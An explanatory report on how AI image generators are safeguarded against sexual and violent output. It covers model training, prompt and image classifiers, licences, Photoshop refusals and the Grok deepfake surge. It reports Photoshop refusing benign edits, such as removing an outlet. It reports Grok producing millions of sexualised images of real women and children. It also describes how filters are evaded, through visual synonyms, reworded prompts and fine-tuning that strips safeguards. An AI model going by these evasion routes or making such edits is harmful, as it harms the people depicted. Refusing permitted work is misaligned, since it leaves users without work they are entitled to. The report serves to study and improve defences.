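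Li and colleagues report that SHACE resists recovery better than earlier methods. But they designed it for people who train a model on unrelated subjects, such as their own dog, and deliberate training on explicit pictures is harder to resist. Kamachee and colleagues describe another method, from 2025, that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit material while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. That would stop a casual attempt, but a determined person could train for longer.

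### What companies disclose about these methods

Black Forest Labs is one of the few companies that publicly describe this kind of training. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* reports "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" to suppress certain concepts, both when users type a prompt and when they upload a photograph. An outside company tested the model, Black Forest Labs trained it further in response, and a final test with about 2,800 prompts followed. The card doesn't name the training method or list the suppressed concepts. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), which covers an earlier editing model, mentions "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training" in a single sentence.

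The training targets CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. For gore, the company offers a separate filter on its hosted service, which business customers can adjust. The training's success in suppressing sexual images of real people is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles violence.

Black Forest Labs reported that this training reduced "vulnerabilities" across the FLUX.2 family by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Human reviewers judged the pictures, and comparing a model with its own earlier versions is fairer than comparing it with a competitor's model. However, the company showed its failure rates only relative to the worst model in the test, so readers can't tell how often its models failed.

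The smallest and fastest FLUX.2 models had the fewest vulnerabilities, which seems to contradict what Ziv and Sharif found. One likely reason is that Black Forest Labs tested its models before, during and after the training that made them faster, so it could correct problems along the way. Ziv and Sharif mostly applied existing erasure methods to fast models that were already finished.

Black Forest Labs says its evaluation could not directly measure whether the safeguards survive further training by users. It expects them to be harder to remove than those in other models, but has published no test of this. None of the developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported such a test either.

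## Checking requests and finished images

Even after a company filters the training data and retrains the model, the model can still produce some sexual and violent pictures, so a company with a hosted service also checks each request and each finished image. According to the DALL·E 3 system card, in late 2023 OpenAI applied four safeguards to ChatGPT image requests before the generator started: word lists, a text classifier, the chat model's ability to refuse, and a step that rewrote the prompt. An image classifier then checked the result.

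### Checking the words

The simplest check is a blocklist: software stops a request if the prompt contains a listed word. OpenAI compiled its lists from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for likely problems, and what early users had produced. Checking a list takes almost no time, and it works well for things with fixed names, such as public figures, but badly for violence. Blocking the word "blood" would stop the field hospital request, but also a request for a still life with blood oranges, and a list can't catch a violent scene described entirely in words that nobody thought to include.

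A text classifier scores the whole message instead. With enough examples, it can learn that "shoot" is harmless next to "wedding" but probably harmful next to "prisoner". OpenAI ran its existing classifier, the Moderation API, on messages between ChatGPT and the user, and refused the request if a message appeared to break its rules. The teacher's request mentions blood and implies wounds, so a classifier with a strict threshold might have blocked it.

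In ChatGPT, the chat model could also refuse a request. GPT-4 read the user's words and wrote the prompt for DALL·E 3, and in some contexts it declined to write one. A chat model can consider the rest of the conversation, so a teacher who had just asked for a lesson plan on trench medicine might be more likely to get a bloody image than someone who opened by asking for one. But nobody verifies this context, so a user can invent it.

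OpenAI later measured how much these refusals add in its next image generator, which was part of the chat model GPT-4o. The company turned thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to obtain forbidden pictures into an automatic test. In *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that the system avoided breaking policy in 95.5% of cases with only the blocks on prompts and finished images. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, removing about a third of the remaining violations, but the system also refused more requests that broke no rule.

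Instead of refusing a request, the chat model can change it so that the user still gets a picture. GPT-4 expanded short requests into detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI used the same step to bring prompts into line with its policies. When a user requested the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, GPT-4's prompt described "a political leader" on the beach instead.

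Rewriting can also distort a harmless request. OpenAI had instructed the language model to describe people more specifically, partly because DALL·E 3 otherwise tended to draw them as young, white and female. In one case, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man to a request about tiny potato kings, as one of their subjects. Passing the prompt through a second language model made the rewriting follow OpenAI's guidelines more closely, scoring up to 77.1 on an internal scale, compared with 64.0 for better instructions alone. OpenAI launched with the instructions alone because a second model would have made the system slower and more complex.

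OpenAI tested its finished system on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce a picture of a public figure. The results give some idea of what each of these safeguards contributes.

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image system refused | 29.0% |
| A picture without a public figure | about 36.5% |
| A picture of a public figure | about 0.7% |

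More than a third of the prompts thus led to an acceptable picture. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those depended on rewriting, and some might have been harmless without it. It published no such breakdown for sexual or violent prompts. Names are also easier to remove from a prompt than violence. If rewriting removed the blood and bandages from the teacher's request, the picture would show little of the field hospital.

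The safeguards can also depend on how a person reaches the generator. OpenAI's testers used DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and through the developer interface. The two had different protections in some cases, so a good result in one doesn't guarantee the same in the other.

### Why the words cannot settle what the picture will show

A check on the prompt can judge what somebody asked for, but it can't judge the picture, which doesn't exist yet. Microsoft says a picture from its MAI-Image-2.6 can have up to 2.36 million pixels. A twenty-word prompt leaves most of them undecided, and the generator fills them in from what it learned in training. It also starts from random noise, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time.

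An innocent prompt can therefore produce an unacceptable picture, as the picnic prompt did. Early versions of DALL·E 3 also occasionally generated images of nudity in a medical setting, which OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time.

In tests, the reverse is more common: a prompt written to produce a forbidden image results in an allowed one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes 3,112 images made from prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce forbidden pictures. Only 685, or 22%, broke the rules. In the other cases, the generator failed to follow the prompt or produced something milder than the prompt described.

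Some users also word their requests to get past the check. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to what the company calls visual synonyms, harmless words for things that look like forbidden content. OpenAI concluded that checking the input alone was not enough. The wording is an even less reliable guide when a user uploads a photograph, because the person in it may be real.

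Checking the prompt first is still worthwhile. Refusing a request at this stage saves the computing power needed to draw the picture, and it is much better never to create child sexual abuse material than to delete it a second later. The prompt can also contain information that is hard to see in the picture, such as the name of the person it is meant to show.

### Comparing the picture with a list of concepts

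The first generation of image checkers needed very little training. The best-known example is the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. It uses CLIP, which turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The checker contains the lists for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". When the generator finishes a picture, CLIP turns that into numbers too, and the checker blocks it under this rule:

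block if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i from 1 to 20

Here v is the list of numbers for the picture, cᵢ is the list for one of the concepts, and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The cosine is higher when the two lists are more alike. If the threshold for "nude" is 0.20, the checker blocks a picture that scores 0.23 for "nude", even if it scores close to zero for the other 19 concepts.

This approach lets a developer add a concept just by typing a word and choosing a threshold. But it relies on what CLIP associates with that word, and CLIP may rate an image of a marble Venus as nearly as close a match for "nude" as a pornographic photograph.

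All 20 concepts concern sexual content. Rando, Paleka and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the checker to find this out because its developers had documented it so poorly. Their paper, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reports that the checker ignores violence and gore. It would therefore pass the field hospital scene, as well as a far bloodier one with no medical or historical purpose.

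Opinions vary on how well the checker handles sexual content. Schramowski and colleagues decided not to use it in their research because it flagged too many harmless pictures, although they considered it suitable for warning users. Qu and colleagues compared five small classifiers, and the checker had the highest overall score for sexual images. Its F1 score fell from 0.833 on real-world images to 0.727 on AI-generated ones, which are the only kind it has to judge in practice.

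The table compares it with four other checkers from the same tests. MultiHeaded is a small classifier that its makers trained on 800 labelled AI-generated pictures. Q16 compares the picture with two descriptions, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. The numbers that represent these descriptions have been adjusted through training. LLaVA, like GPT-4V, is a general-purpose model that can answer questions about a picture.

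| Checker | Sexual, real-world | Sexual, AI-generated | Violent, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | not covered |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.533 |
| Q16 | not covered | not covered | 0.612 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.712 |

MultiHeaded did better than Stable Diffusion's checker on AI-generated sexual images, despite having few training examples. This suggests that a company should train its checker on the kind of picture it will judge. Every checker that covered both violence and sexual content did worse on violence. Qu and colleagues found that some classifiers often missed artistic pictures of fighting. Violent scenes probably vary more in appearance than naked bodies do.

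To cover both violent and sexual content, researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it. The pair's F1 score across all the categories it covers was only 0.665.

### Training a classifier for the purpose

In 2023, OpenAI built its own classifier for DALL·E 3 to detect "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual material. OpenAI still used CLIP to turn each picture into numbers, but trained a small additional model to convert those numbers into a score for racy content. It put most of its effort into the training examples.

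The company needed many pictures labelled racy or not racy. It first tried to save effort by running a text classifier on users' prompts and giving each picture the same label as its prompt. This failed because prompts classified as unsafe often produced harmless pictures, so many pictures in the training set had the wrong label.

To correct the labels, OpenAI used a Microsoft image-checking service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. The service also gives a yes-or-no verdict, but OpenAI found these verdicts unreliable and chose its own threshold. It sorted the pictures in each group by score, took 1,024 of them spread evenly across the range, and had staff look at them. This showed roughly where harmless pictures gave way to racy ones, and OpenAI used that point to relabel the whole set, which was much larger.

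Another problem was pictures that were harmless except for one small area, such as a detailed drawing of a busy street with a pornographic poster on a distant wall. A classifier that summarizes the whole scene may give the poster very little weight. To correct this, OpenAI made artificial examples from 100,000 pictures that were almost certainly harmless and 100,000 that were almost certainly racy. It cut out a region covering 20% of each harmless picture and filled the gap with a racy one.

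OpenAI made two copies of each harmless picture. It pasted racy content into one and another harmless picture into the same place in the other, so the copies differed only in the content of that region. If every picture with a pasted region had been racy, the classifier could have learned to detect the edges of the paste instead of the racy content.

The last improvement had the classifier check more of each picture, with no change to its training. It had been examining only the central part, so it could miss something at the edge of a wide or tall picture. OpenAI instead had it score three overlapping sections, such as the left, centre and right, and used the highest score.

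OpenAI tested each version on several sets of pictures, including 64 difficult racy ones, many with only a small offensive area. Each row of the table shows the version above it with one more change.

| Version | Difficult images caught, out of 64 | Racy images from the early trial caught | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
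| Corrected labels | 24 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 31 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Pasted regions | 41 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three sections | 50 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels helped most. It let the filter catch 17 more of the 64 difficult images while cutting false positives from 16.9% to 9.6%, and moving the threshold could not have improved both.

The pasted regions helped the classifier catch ten more difficult images but made no difference on the pictures from the early trial, presumably because few of those had the problem the pasting was meant to solve. Scoring three sections of each picture helped the final version catch nine more difficult images. When OpenAI tried the same thing with the first version, it caught only one more, probably because examining more of a picture does little good if the classifier can't recognise what is there.

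The classifier caught 78.1% of the 64 images and missed the other 14. With so few images, each one changes the result by 1.6 percentage points. The result may also be somewhat higher than it would be on a new set, because OpenAI used the same images to compare its ideas. In another test set, the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless picture in ten. OpenAI could tolerate these errors more easily because the generator made another attempt whenever a picture was flagged.

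The card does not describe a comparable classifier for violence. The method would need few changes, but someone would first have to decide how much violence is acceptable. That line is harder to draw than the one for sexual content, because legitimate pictures, such as one of a field hospital, can fall close to it.

### A model that judges the request and the picture together

OpenAI has since replaced much of this with larger models. In April 2026, the first check on a request to ChatGPT Images 2.0 was still a set of text classifiers. By September, when OpenAI published the card for Images 2.5, a large language model did this check, following instructions written for the task. A request that passes goes on to the safety reasoning model, which can judge text and pictures together. OpenAI trained it to reason about a prompt's purpose and whether the prompt complies with the content policies.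 If any input, including an uploaded photograph, breaks a policy, the system does not generate an image. Otherwise, it generates the image and the same model checks the result.

An older image classifier scores a picture for a category such as "racy" regardless of the user's purpose. A model that has the prompt, the picture and the policy together can in principle distinguish a teacher's picture of a field hospital from one that glorifies the same injuries. OpenAI doesn't publish enough to show how often its model gets such cases right.

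The wording of the policy matters more with this kind of check. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, its overall F1 score was 0.61. The score rose to 0.68 when the instructions defined the unsafe categories, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to forget its own definition of "unsafe". A company can therefore improve its checks by rewriting the instructions, though poor wording can also make them worse.

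OpenAI used the same reasoning model to add a policy on biological dangers, after an expert found that some diagrams from Images 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances. It also says it used to judge the whole system by whether a picture matched a category on a list, and now asks more often whether the picture could do real harm.

Large models used to be too expensive for checking generated images. GPT-4V cost two cents an image in 2024. At that price, it would cost $60 million each week to check the 3 billion images people make with OpenAI's tools, though OpenAI presumably pays far less to run its own model. GPT-4V also took about three seconds per image, which is too slow for checking a huge training set but tolerable for a user already waiting for a picture.

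Microsoft mentions both prompt filtering and output filtering for MAI-Image-2.6, but doesn't explain how either works or how much each one catches.

### How much each layer adds

The Images 2.0 card is unusual because it reports separately what the prompt check and the image check caught. An automated grader judged each of the 3,112 images from adversarial prompts ten times and used the consensus to identify the 685 violating images. OpenAI then measured whether each check would have stopped each of those images.

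- The image layer caught 598 of the 685, or 87.3%.
- The prompt layer caught 529, or 77.2%.
- The prompt layer caught 60, or 8.8%, that the image layer had missed.
- At least one of the layers caught 658, or 96.1%.
- Neither layer caught the other 27, or 3.9%.

The card doesn't include the number of images that both layers caught, but it can be calculated. The prompt layer caught 529 images, including 60 that the image layer didn't catch, so both layers caught 469. The image layer caught 598 in total, so it caught 129 that the prompt layer didn't.

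| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The prompt layer caught 77.2% of violating images, but the image layer also caught most of these. The prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 images that the image layer missed, which raised the total caught from 87.3% to 96.1%. The image layer adds more when it is counted as the second check, because it caught 129 of the 156 images that the prompt layer missed.

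The two layers also shared some weaknesses. The prompt layer caught 77.2% of images overall but 69% of the 87 that the image layer missed. 27 images escaped both layers, compared with about 20 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated (685 × 12.7% × 22.8% = 19.8). That gap is fairly small, which suggests that checking words and checking pictures are different enough to be worth combining. Two image classifiers trained on similar data would probably share more of their mistakes.

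These figures show what each layer would have caught, but in normal use the prompt layer acts first. It would have blocked the requests for 529 of the images before the generator drew them, leaving 156 violating images for the image layer instead of 685.

OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn forbidden requests into safe images where it can. The mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough to study.

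| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |
| Uncaught, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The safety system missed 12.5% of violating images in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% without it, but users were about equally likely to receive a violating image in either mode. Thinking mode had probably already dealt with the obvious cases, leaving the violations that are hardest to detect. A company that reports only the share of violating images its checks catch could therefore make an improved generator look more dangerous.

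The results depend on the grader, which is also an AI model. If the grader and the safety model both classify the same violating picture as harmless, it counts as safe and doesn't appear among the 27. The card also omits how many of the 2,427 acceptable images the two layers would have blocked, so it gives recall but not precision. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown by layer for Images 2.5. On a similar test, that model's overall rate of unsafe pictures shown was 1.09%.

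### Reviewing accounts

A rate below 1% may not deter somebody willing to keep trying. If each adversarial prompt has a 0.87% chance of producing a violating picture that neither layer catches, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 prompts has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 8%. Real attempts are not independent because people learn from each refusal, which makes stopping them early more useful.

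Reviewing an account's requests together can also reveal patterns that a single request doesn't show. One request for a picture of a wounded soldier is probably for a history lesson, but fifty requests in an evening, each slightly bloodier than the last and most of them refused, suggest that the user is testing what the filter will allow. The company can do this review after the user has received a picture, so it has time to use slower models and human reviewers.

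OpenAI says it has expanded both its live monitoring and this later review. Its most detailed account concerns biological misuse. Reasoning models look for suspicious conversations, using signals from the model that checks images, and people also review cases. OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts when the misuse continues. OpenAI doesn't say in the cards whether violent and sexual requests get the same treatment, or how many people have lost their accounts.

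Black Forest Labs filters prompts, uploads and finished images on its own hosted service. Some of the filters come from Microsoft and from Hive, a company that sells content-checking tools. Black Forest Labs says it may ban users and developers who deliberately and repeatedly break its rules on the service.

### What the maker of an open-weight model can ask of others

Black Forest Labs can't run these checks for people who download its models, but it can require them to run their own. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to use filters that prevent "unlawful or infringing content" or to have somebody review the pictures before sharing them. The licence also forbids users to remove protections from the model, applies the same conditions to modified versions, and ends automatically if a user breaks it.

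Black Forest Labs supplies filters with FLUX.2 [dev], though people may use others. According to the model's card, the company may contact known users at random to confirm that they have a filter or a review process. It can't contact users it doesn't know about, which probably includes anyone running the model on a home computer.

Businesses that pay to use the models face stricter conditions. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) allow the company to require a business to use particular filters, if the demand is reasonable. The business must report how much it uses the model, for instance the number of images it makes, and must delete the model when the licence ends. It must also cover Black Forest Labs against legal claims over the pictures its customers make, which gives it a financial reason to filter them. But Black Forest Labs can't tell from the number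 of images what they show, and the terms state that it has no control over the business's filters.

Both licences require businesses to filter only unlawful or infringing content, not gory pictures or ordinary pornography where those are legal. A business could comply and still offer customers pictures that Midjourney or OpenAI would refuse to make.

Some models come with even fewer conditions. Black Forest Labs released the smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use and alter the files for almost any purpose. The model card for one of them, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists uses the company considers unacceptable, including non-consensual intimate images, but also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The list is therefore a request rather than a licence condition, although the law still applies to whoever makes the pictures.

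The maker of such a model leaves the business hosting it to decide which checks to add, and the host may leave some of them to its customers. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page, NVIDIA refers readers to a separate NVIDIA safety model that can run before and after generation. It also tells them to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and limits on access.

These filters would make a large difference if people used them. Black Forest Labs says that further tests with Cinder, which had tried to make Black Forest Labs' models produce illegal pictures, suggested that ordinary moderation could nearly eliminate the weaknesses that remained after training, but it published no figures. The tests concerned illegal sexual pictures, so they are weak evidence about gore.

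When a host doesn't comply, Black Forest Labs can end the licence and send takedown requests to the websites and businesses involved. But the company acknowledges that it can't withdraw every copy of a model if somebody discovers a weakness after release. OpenAI, by contrast, could change its checks for every user of Images 2.0 by updating its own servers. An improved filter from Black Forest Labs protects only the people who choose to install it, and the older models remain in use. In November 2026, the company listed FLUX 3 Image Klein as its current open-weight image generator and FLUX.2 as the previous generation, and the files for both were still available to download.

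## Editing photographs of real people

The filter on an AI photo editor has to check the uploaded photograph and the instruction as well as the finished picture, and each can look harmless on its own. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" as an example of what people asked the chatbot Grok to do with photographs of strangers. The same instruction could be harmless if a swimwear designer gave it for a photograph of a mannequin.

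| Uploaded picture | "Move the scene to a beach" | "Change the clothes to a bikini" |
|---|---|---|
| Shop mannequin | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Classmate's school portrait | Acceptable | Harmful |

A service has to check the photograph and the instruction together, as OpenAI's safety reasoning model does, because separate checks can't get all four cases right. Blocking the portrait also blocks the harmless beach scene, and blocking the instruction also blocks the designer's request.

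Checking only the finished picture may not be enough either, because a picture of a woman in a bikini could be an ordinary holiday photo. A checker that also has the original can tell that the edit removed her clothes.

Editing also makes the result more convincing. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image model that was better at keeping the face from the original photograph, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). This is useful for retouching a family portrait, but it also makes the person in a sexual edit recognisable to friends and employers.

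### What a service can work out from a photograph

A service can estimate how old somebody looks, but a seventeen-year-old and a nineteen-year-old may look the same age. A company can allow for this by refusing to sexualise photographs of anyone who looks under, say, 25, and accepting that this will also rule out photographs of some adults.

Other checks for minors are less useful for photo edits. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it used lists of known abuse images, along with classifiers that looked for words such as "child". But an ordinary school portrait isn't on those lists, and a keyword check can't estimate the age of the person in the photo. xAI later said it had improved its detection of minors in images.

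Famous people are easier to protect than private ones because a company can block their names and could in principle compare an uploaded face with pictures of public figures. Doing the same for everyone else would require a database of private people's faces, which would itself be a privacy problem. In June 2026, WIRED tried prompts for degrading pictures of celebrities on several services. IBTimes UK reported that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Google's Gemini refused one and carried out another. This test is little evidence of how the same services would treat a photograph of a private person, such as a classmate.

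No check can determine from a photograph alone whether the person in it consented to the edit. The user may be that person, a partner with permission, or a stranger who copied the photograph from a social media page. A tick box records only the user's claim that the person consented.

X and xAI told the commissioner that they had no process for obtaining consent from people shown in sexual deepfakes, and that users were primarily responsible for what they made. The commissioner accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general-purpose service, but considered this a reason to prevent such pictures altogether, because the companies had built and released the tool.

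In practice, that means refusing sexual edits of anyone who appears to be real, even if that person wants the edit. An uploaded portrait may be AI-generated, but a cautious service would treat it as real.

### Adobe's rules for Photoshop

Adobe largely avoids the question of consent by banning nudity regardless of who is in the picture. Its generative AI guidelines, updated on 15 May 2026, prohibit creating "pornographic material or explicit nudity". They separately prohibit nude or sexual depictions of minors and violations of other people's privacy. They make no exception for art or medicine, and they don't specify whether a swimsuit or a bare chest could count as explicit.

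The rule on violence is looser because it only forbids users to "glorify" graphic violence or gore. It would presumably allow a diagram of a surgical procedure.

Adobe says it may review prompts, uploads and results, both automatically and manually, to prevent abuse and filter content. It doesn't say what leads a person to look at a picture, or how often that happens. Somebody at Adobe could therefore see a client's portrait that a photographer uploads. Adobe can disable an account for any violation, and may report to NCMEC any material that exploits minors.

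The guidelines don't mention the other companies' models that Adobe may offer inside its applications. They apply to "Adobe's generative AI features", which might or might not include an outside model that a user selects in Photoshop. The passage on review covers generative features "in Adobe products", which is broader, so Adobe could probably review requests to outside models too. The guidelines don't specify whether the outside company's rules also apply, or which company's decision counts if they disagree.

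### Refusals when the edit has nothing to do with the person

Many Photoshop users want AI to change only the background of a photograph. Steven Williams, who photographs classic nudes, complained on Adobe's user forum that the AI's restrictions on nudity interfered with editing the backgrounds of these photographs. In *Nudity and Semi nudity using AI and its imposed restrictions*, Williams (2024) proposed letting verified professionals work under different rules.

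Others reported refusals for pictures without nudity. In April 2025, a user in the long-running merged thread *Nudity and other issues which appear to violate Adobe Generative AI Guidelines* (2022) said that Photoshop refused to remove a vent cover or an electrical outlet, or to extend a background by 20 pixels, whenever the fully clothed person in the photograph looked "remotely female". A graphic designer in the same thread said that Photoshop blocked beach photographs of people who were shirtless or in swimsuits.

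These posts are reports from annoyed customers, and they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because nobody knows how many edits went through without trouble. The merged thread had 186 replies, some defending Adobe. The posts also predate the current guidelines by a year or more, and Adobe may have changed its filters since then.

Adobe doesn't explain the refusals. One likely cause is that a classifier scores the whole photograph, so visible skin can trigger a refusal even if the user has selected only a patch of wall. Adobe could instead compare the picture before and after the edit. If the person's pixels are identical in both, the edit has not undressed anyone. Adobe would still need to check what the software added around the person, and it has good reason to scan the whole upload for illegal material anyway.

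In another case from February 2025, a user posted a picture that Photoshop had refused to extend. A forum volunteer suggested that the software had mistaken stains on a shirt for blood. Another volunteer tried the same picture and got two refusals, but Photoshop later accepted it unchanged. The second volunteer called this a bug.

It could also be normal behavior for an output check. Each attempt fills the new area differently and gets a slightly different score. If Photoshop blocked results scoring above 0.60 and three attempts scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.58, it would block the first two and show the third. One user noticed that refusals came late in the process and guessed that a second program was checking the results. Adobe says in its guidelines that it may review results, but not that this caused the refusals here.

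Users in the February discussion proposed a tiered system in which people who verified their age or profession would accept stricter terms and face fewer limits. Another participant objected that people use nudes to bully and extort, and that generative AI makes this easy. With verification, Adobe would know more about the person using Photoshop and could punish misuse more easily, but it still wouldn't know whether the person in the photograph had agreed to the edit.

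### How Grok came to undress strangers

xAI released an editor with much weaker limits on a social network full of other people's photographs. By spring 2025, users of X could ask the @Grok account to edit an image in a public thread, and the account would post the result there for everybody to see. On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including pictures that other users had posted.

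xAI said it already had input and output filters at that point. It told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round them, and that it began investigating on 28 December. The @Grok account apologised that day for a sexualised picture of two young girls. A few days later the account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported.

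On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. Many of the pictures were replies to requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

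The first major restriction limited images from the @Grok account to paying users. The commissioner and the *New York Times* date it to 8 January 2026, while Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January. The restriction sharply reduced the number of pictures, but a subscription doesn't show that the person in a photograph has consented. xAI said that on the same day it also blocked the account from making sexual deepfakes of identifiable people.

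On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the @Grok account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The company also promised to block such pictures for all users of X and Grok in places where they were illegal, but did not immediately name those places. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had banned Grok by then or did so within days. The Philippines ended its ban the following week, after xAI agreed to modify the tool for that market.

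Accounts differ on whether the second restriction applied to Grok's own app and website. xAI told the commissioner that it applied the same preventive measures there on 14 January. But eight days later, Engadget wrote that the standalone app was reportedly still undressing real people, and Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. If xAI did extend the measures then, they were not working well.

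### Estimating how many images Grok made

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. CCDH counted 12,995 of these as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

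To estimate the totals, CCDH scaled up the sample:

estimated total = N × k / n

The published results imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample of about 20,000 represents about 231. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images and 101 that appeared to show children. Multiplying these counts by 231 gives estimates of about 3 million and about 23,000.

The second estimate is less certain because it rests on so few images. For a rare category, the count in a random sample typically varies by about its square root, which for 101 is 10. In 19 samples out of 20, it would fall within about twice that distance of the expected count:

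101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 101 ± 20

A range of 81 to 121 sampled images corresponds to about 19,000 to 28,000 images in all, or roughly 20% either way. Sexualised images were too common in the sample for the square-root rule to apply to the 3 million figure. The general formula gives 1.96 × √(20,000 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 132 sampled images. That corresponds to a margin of about 30,000 images in all, or only about 1%.

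Those margins cover only sampling error. The larger figure depends more on the definition of "sexualised", which included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, people in sexual positions, and pictures with sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would probably count. CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real woman or an invented one, or whether the person who requested it was the person pictured. The 3 million figure is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual images, and AFP noted that the report didn't give one.

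CCDH used an AI tool to classify the sample, and mistakes by the tool would matter most for the count of children. If it had wrongly put one in every 400 of the other images into that category, about 50 of the 101 would be errors. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, but CCDH's table describes the analysis as AI-assisted. If people checked each of the 101 by hand, they should have removed most of these errors, but the count would still leave out any images of children that the tool had missed.

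Separate analyses support this rough scale. The *Times* used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether each picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes a study that began before the surge.

| Analysis | Images examined | Dates of the images | What it counted | Share |
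|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The two results are similar when only women are counted. AI Forensics reported that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which reduces its 53% to about 43%, close to the *Times*'s 41%. The *Times*'s estimate, which it called conservative, amounts to 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, out of 4.4 million images in total.

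AI Forensics also found that 2% of its images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, compared with 0.5% in CCDH's sample. But the 2% figure includes images that were not sexualised and people who looked 18, who would be adults. It also relies on age estimates from Google's Gemini model.

All these figures cover only pictures on X, not what people made privately in the Grok app. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes in the app.

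### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions seem to have greatly reduced the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, it had fallen from over half to close to 10%, according to AI Forensics' figures in the commissioner's report. Most of that drop came before the second restriction, so the earlier measures probably caused much of it.

X's own claim was more modest. In March, it told the commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but did not give the original number, so the commissioner couldn't tell how many remained. xAI gave no figures for its own app.

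Removing the existing pictures took longer. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. CCDH also found that anyone with the direct link could still view images from deleted posts.

Reporters later found new failures. Reuters reported in early February that people could still get Grok to make deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today. In June, WIRED checked hundreds of public links to Grok creations and found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician. Some showed women held captive. Grok doesn't show the dates of these creations, so some may have been months old, but a few had appeared on X only days earlier. The companies didn't answer WIRED's questions but removed the material soon afterwards.

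Researchers told WIRED that the filters added to Grok since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. This evidence suggests that Grok has improved from a very bad starting point but is still more permissive than its main competitors.

### What xAI said, and what the Canadian commissioner made of it

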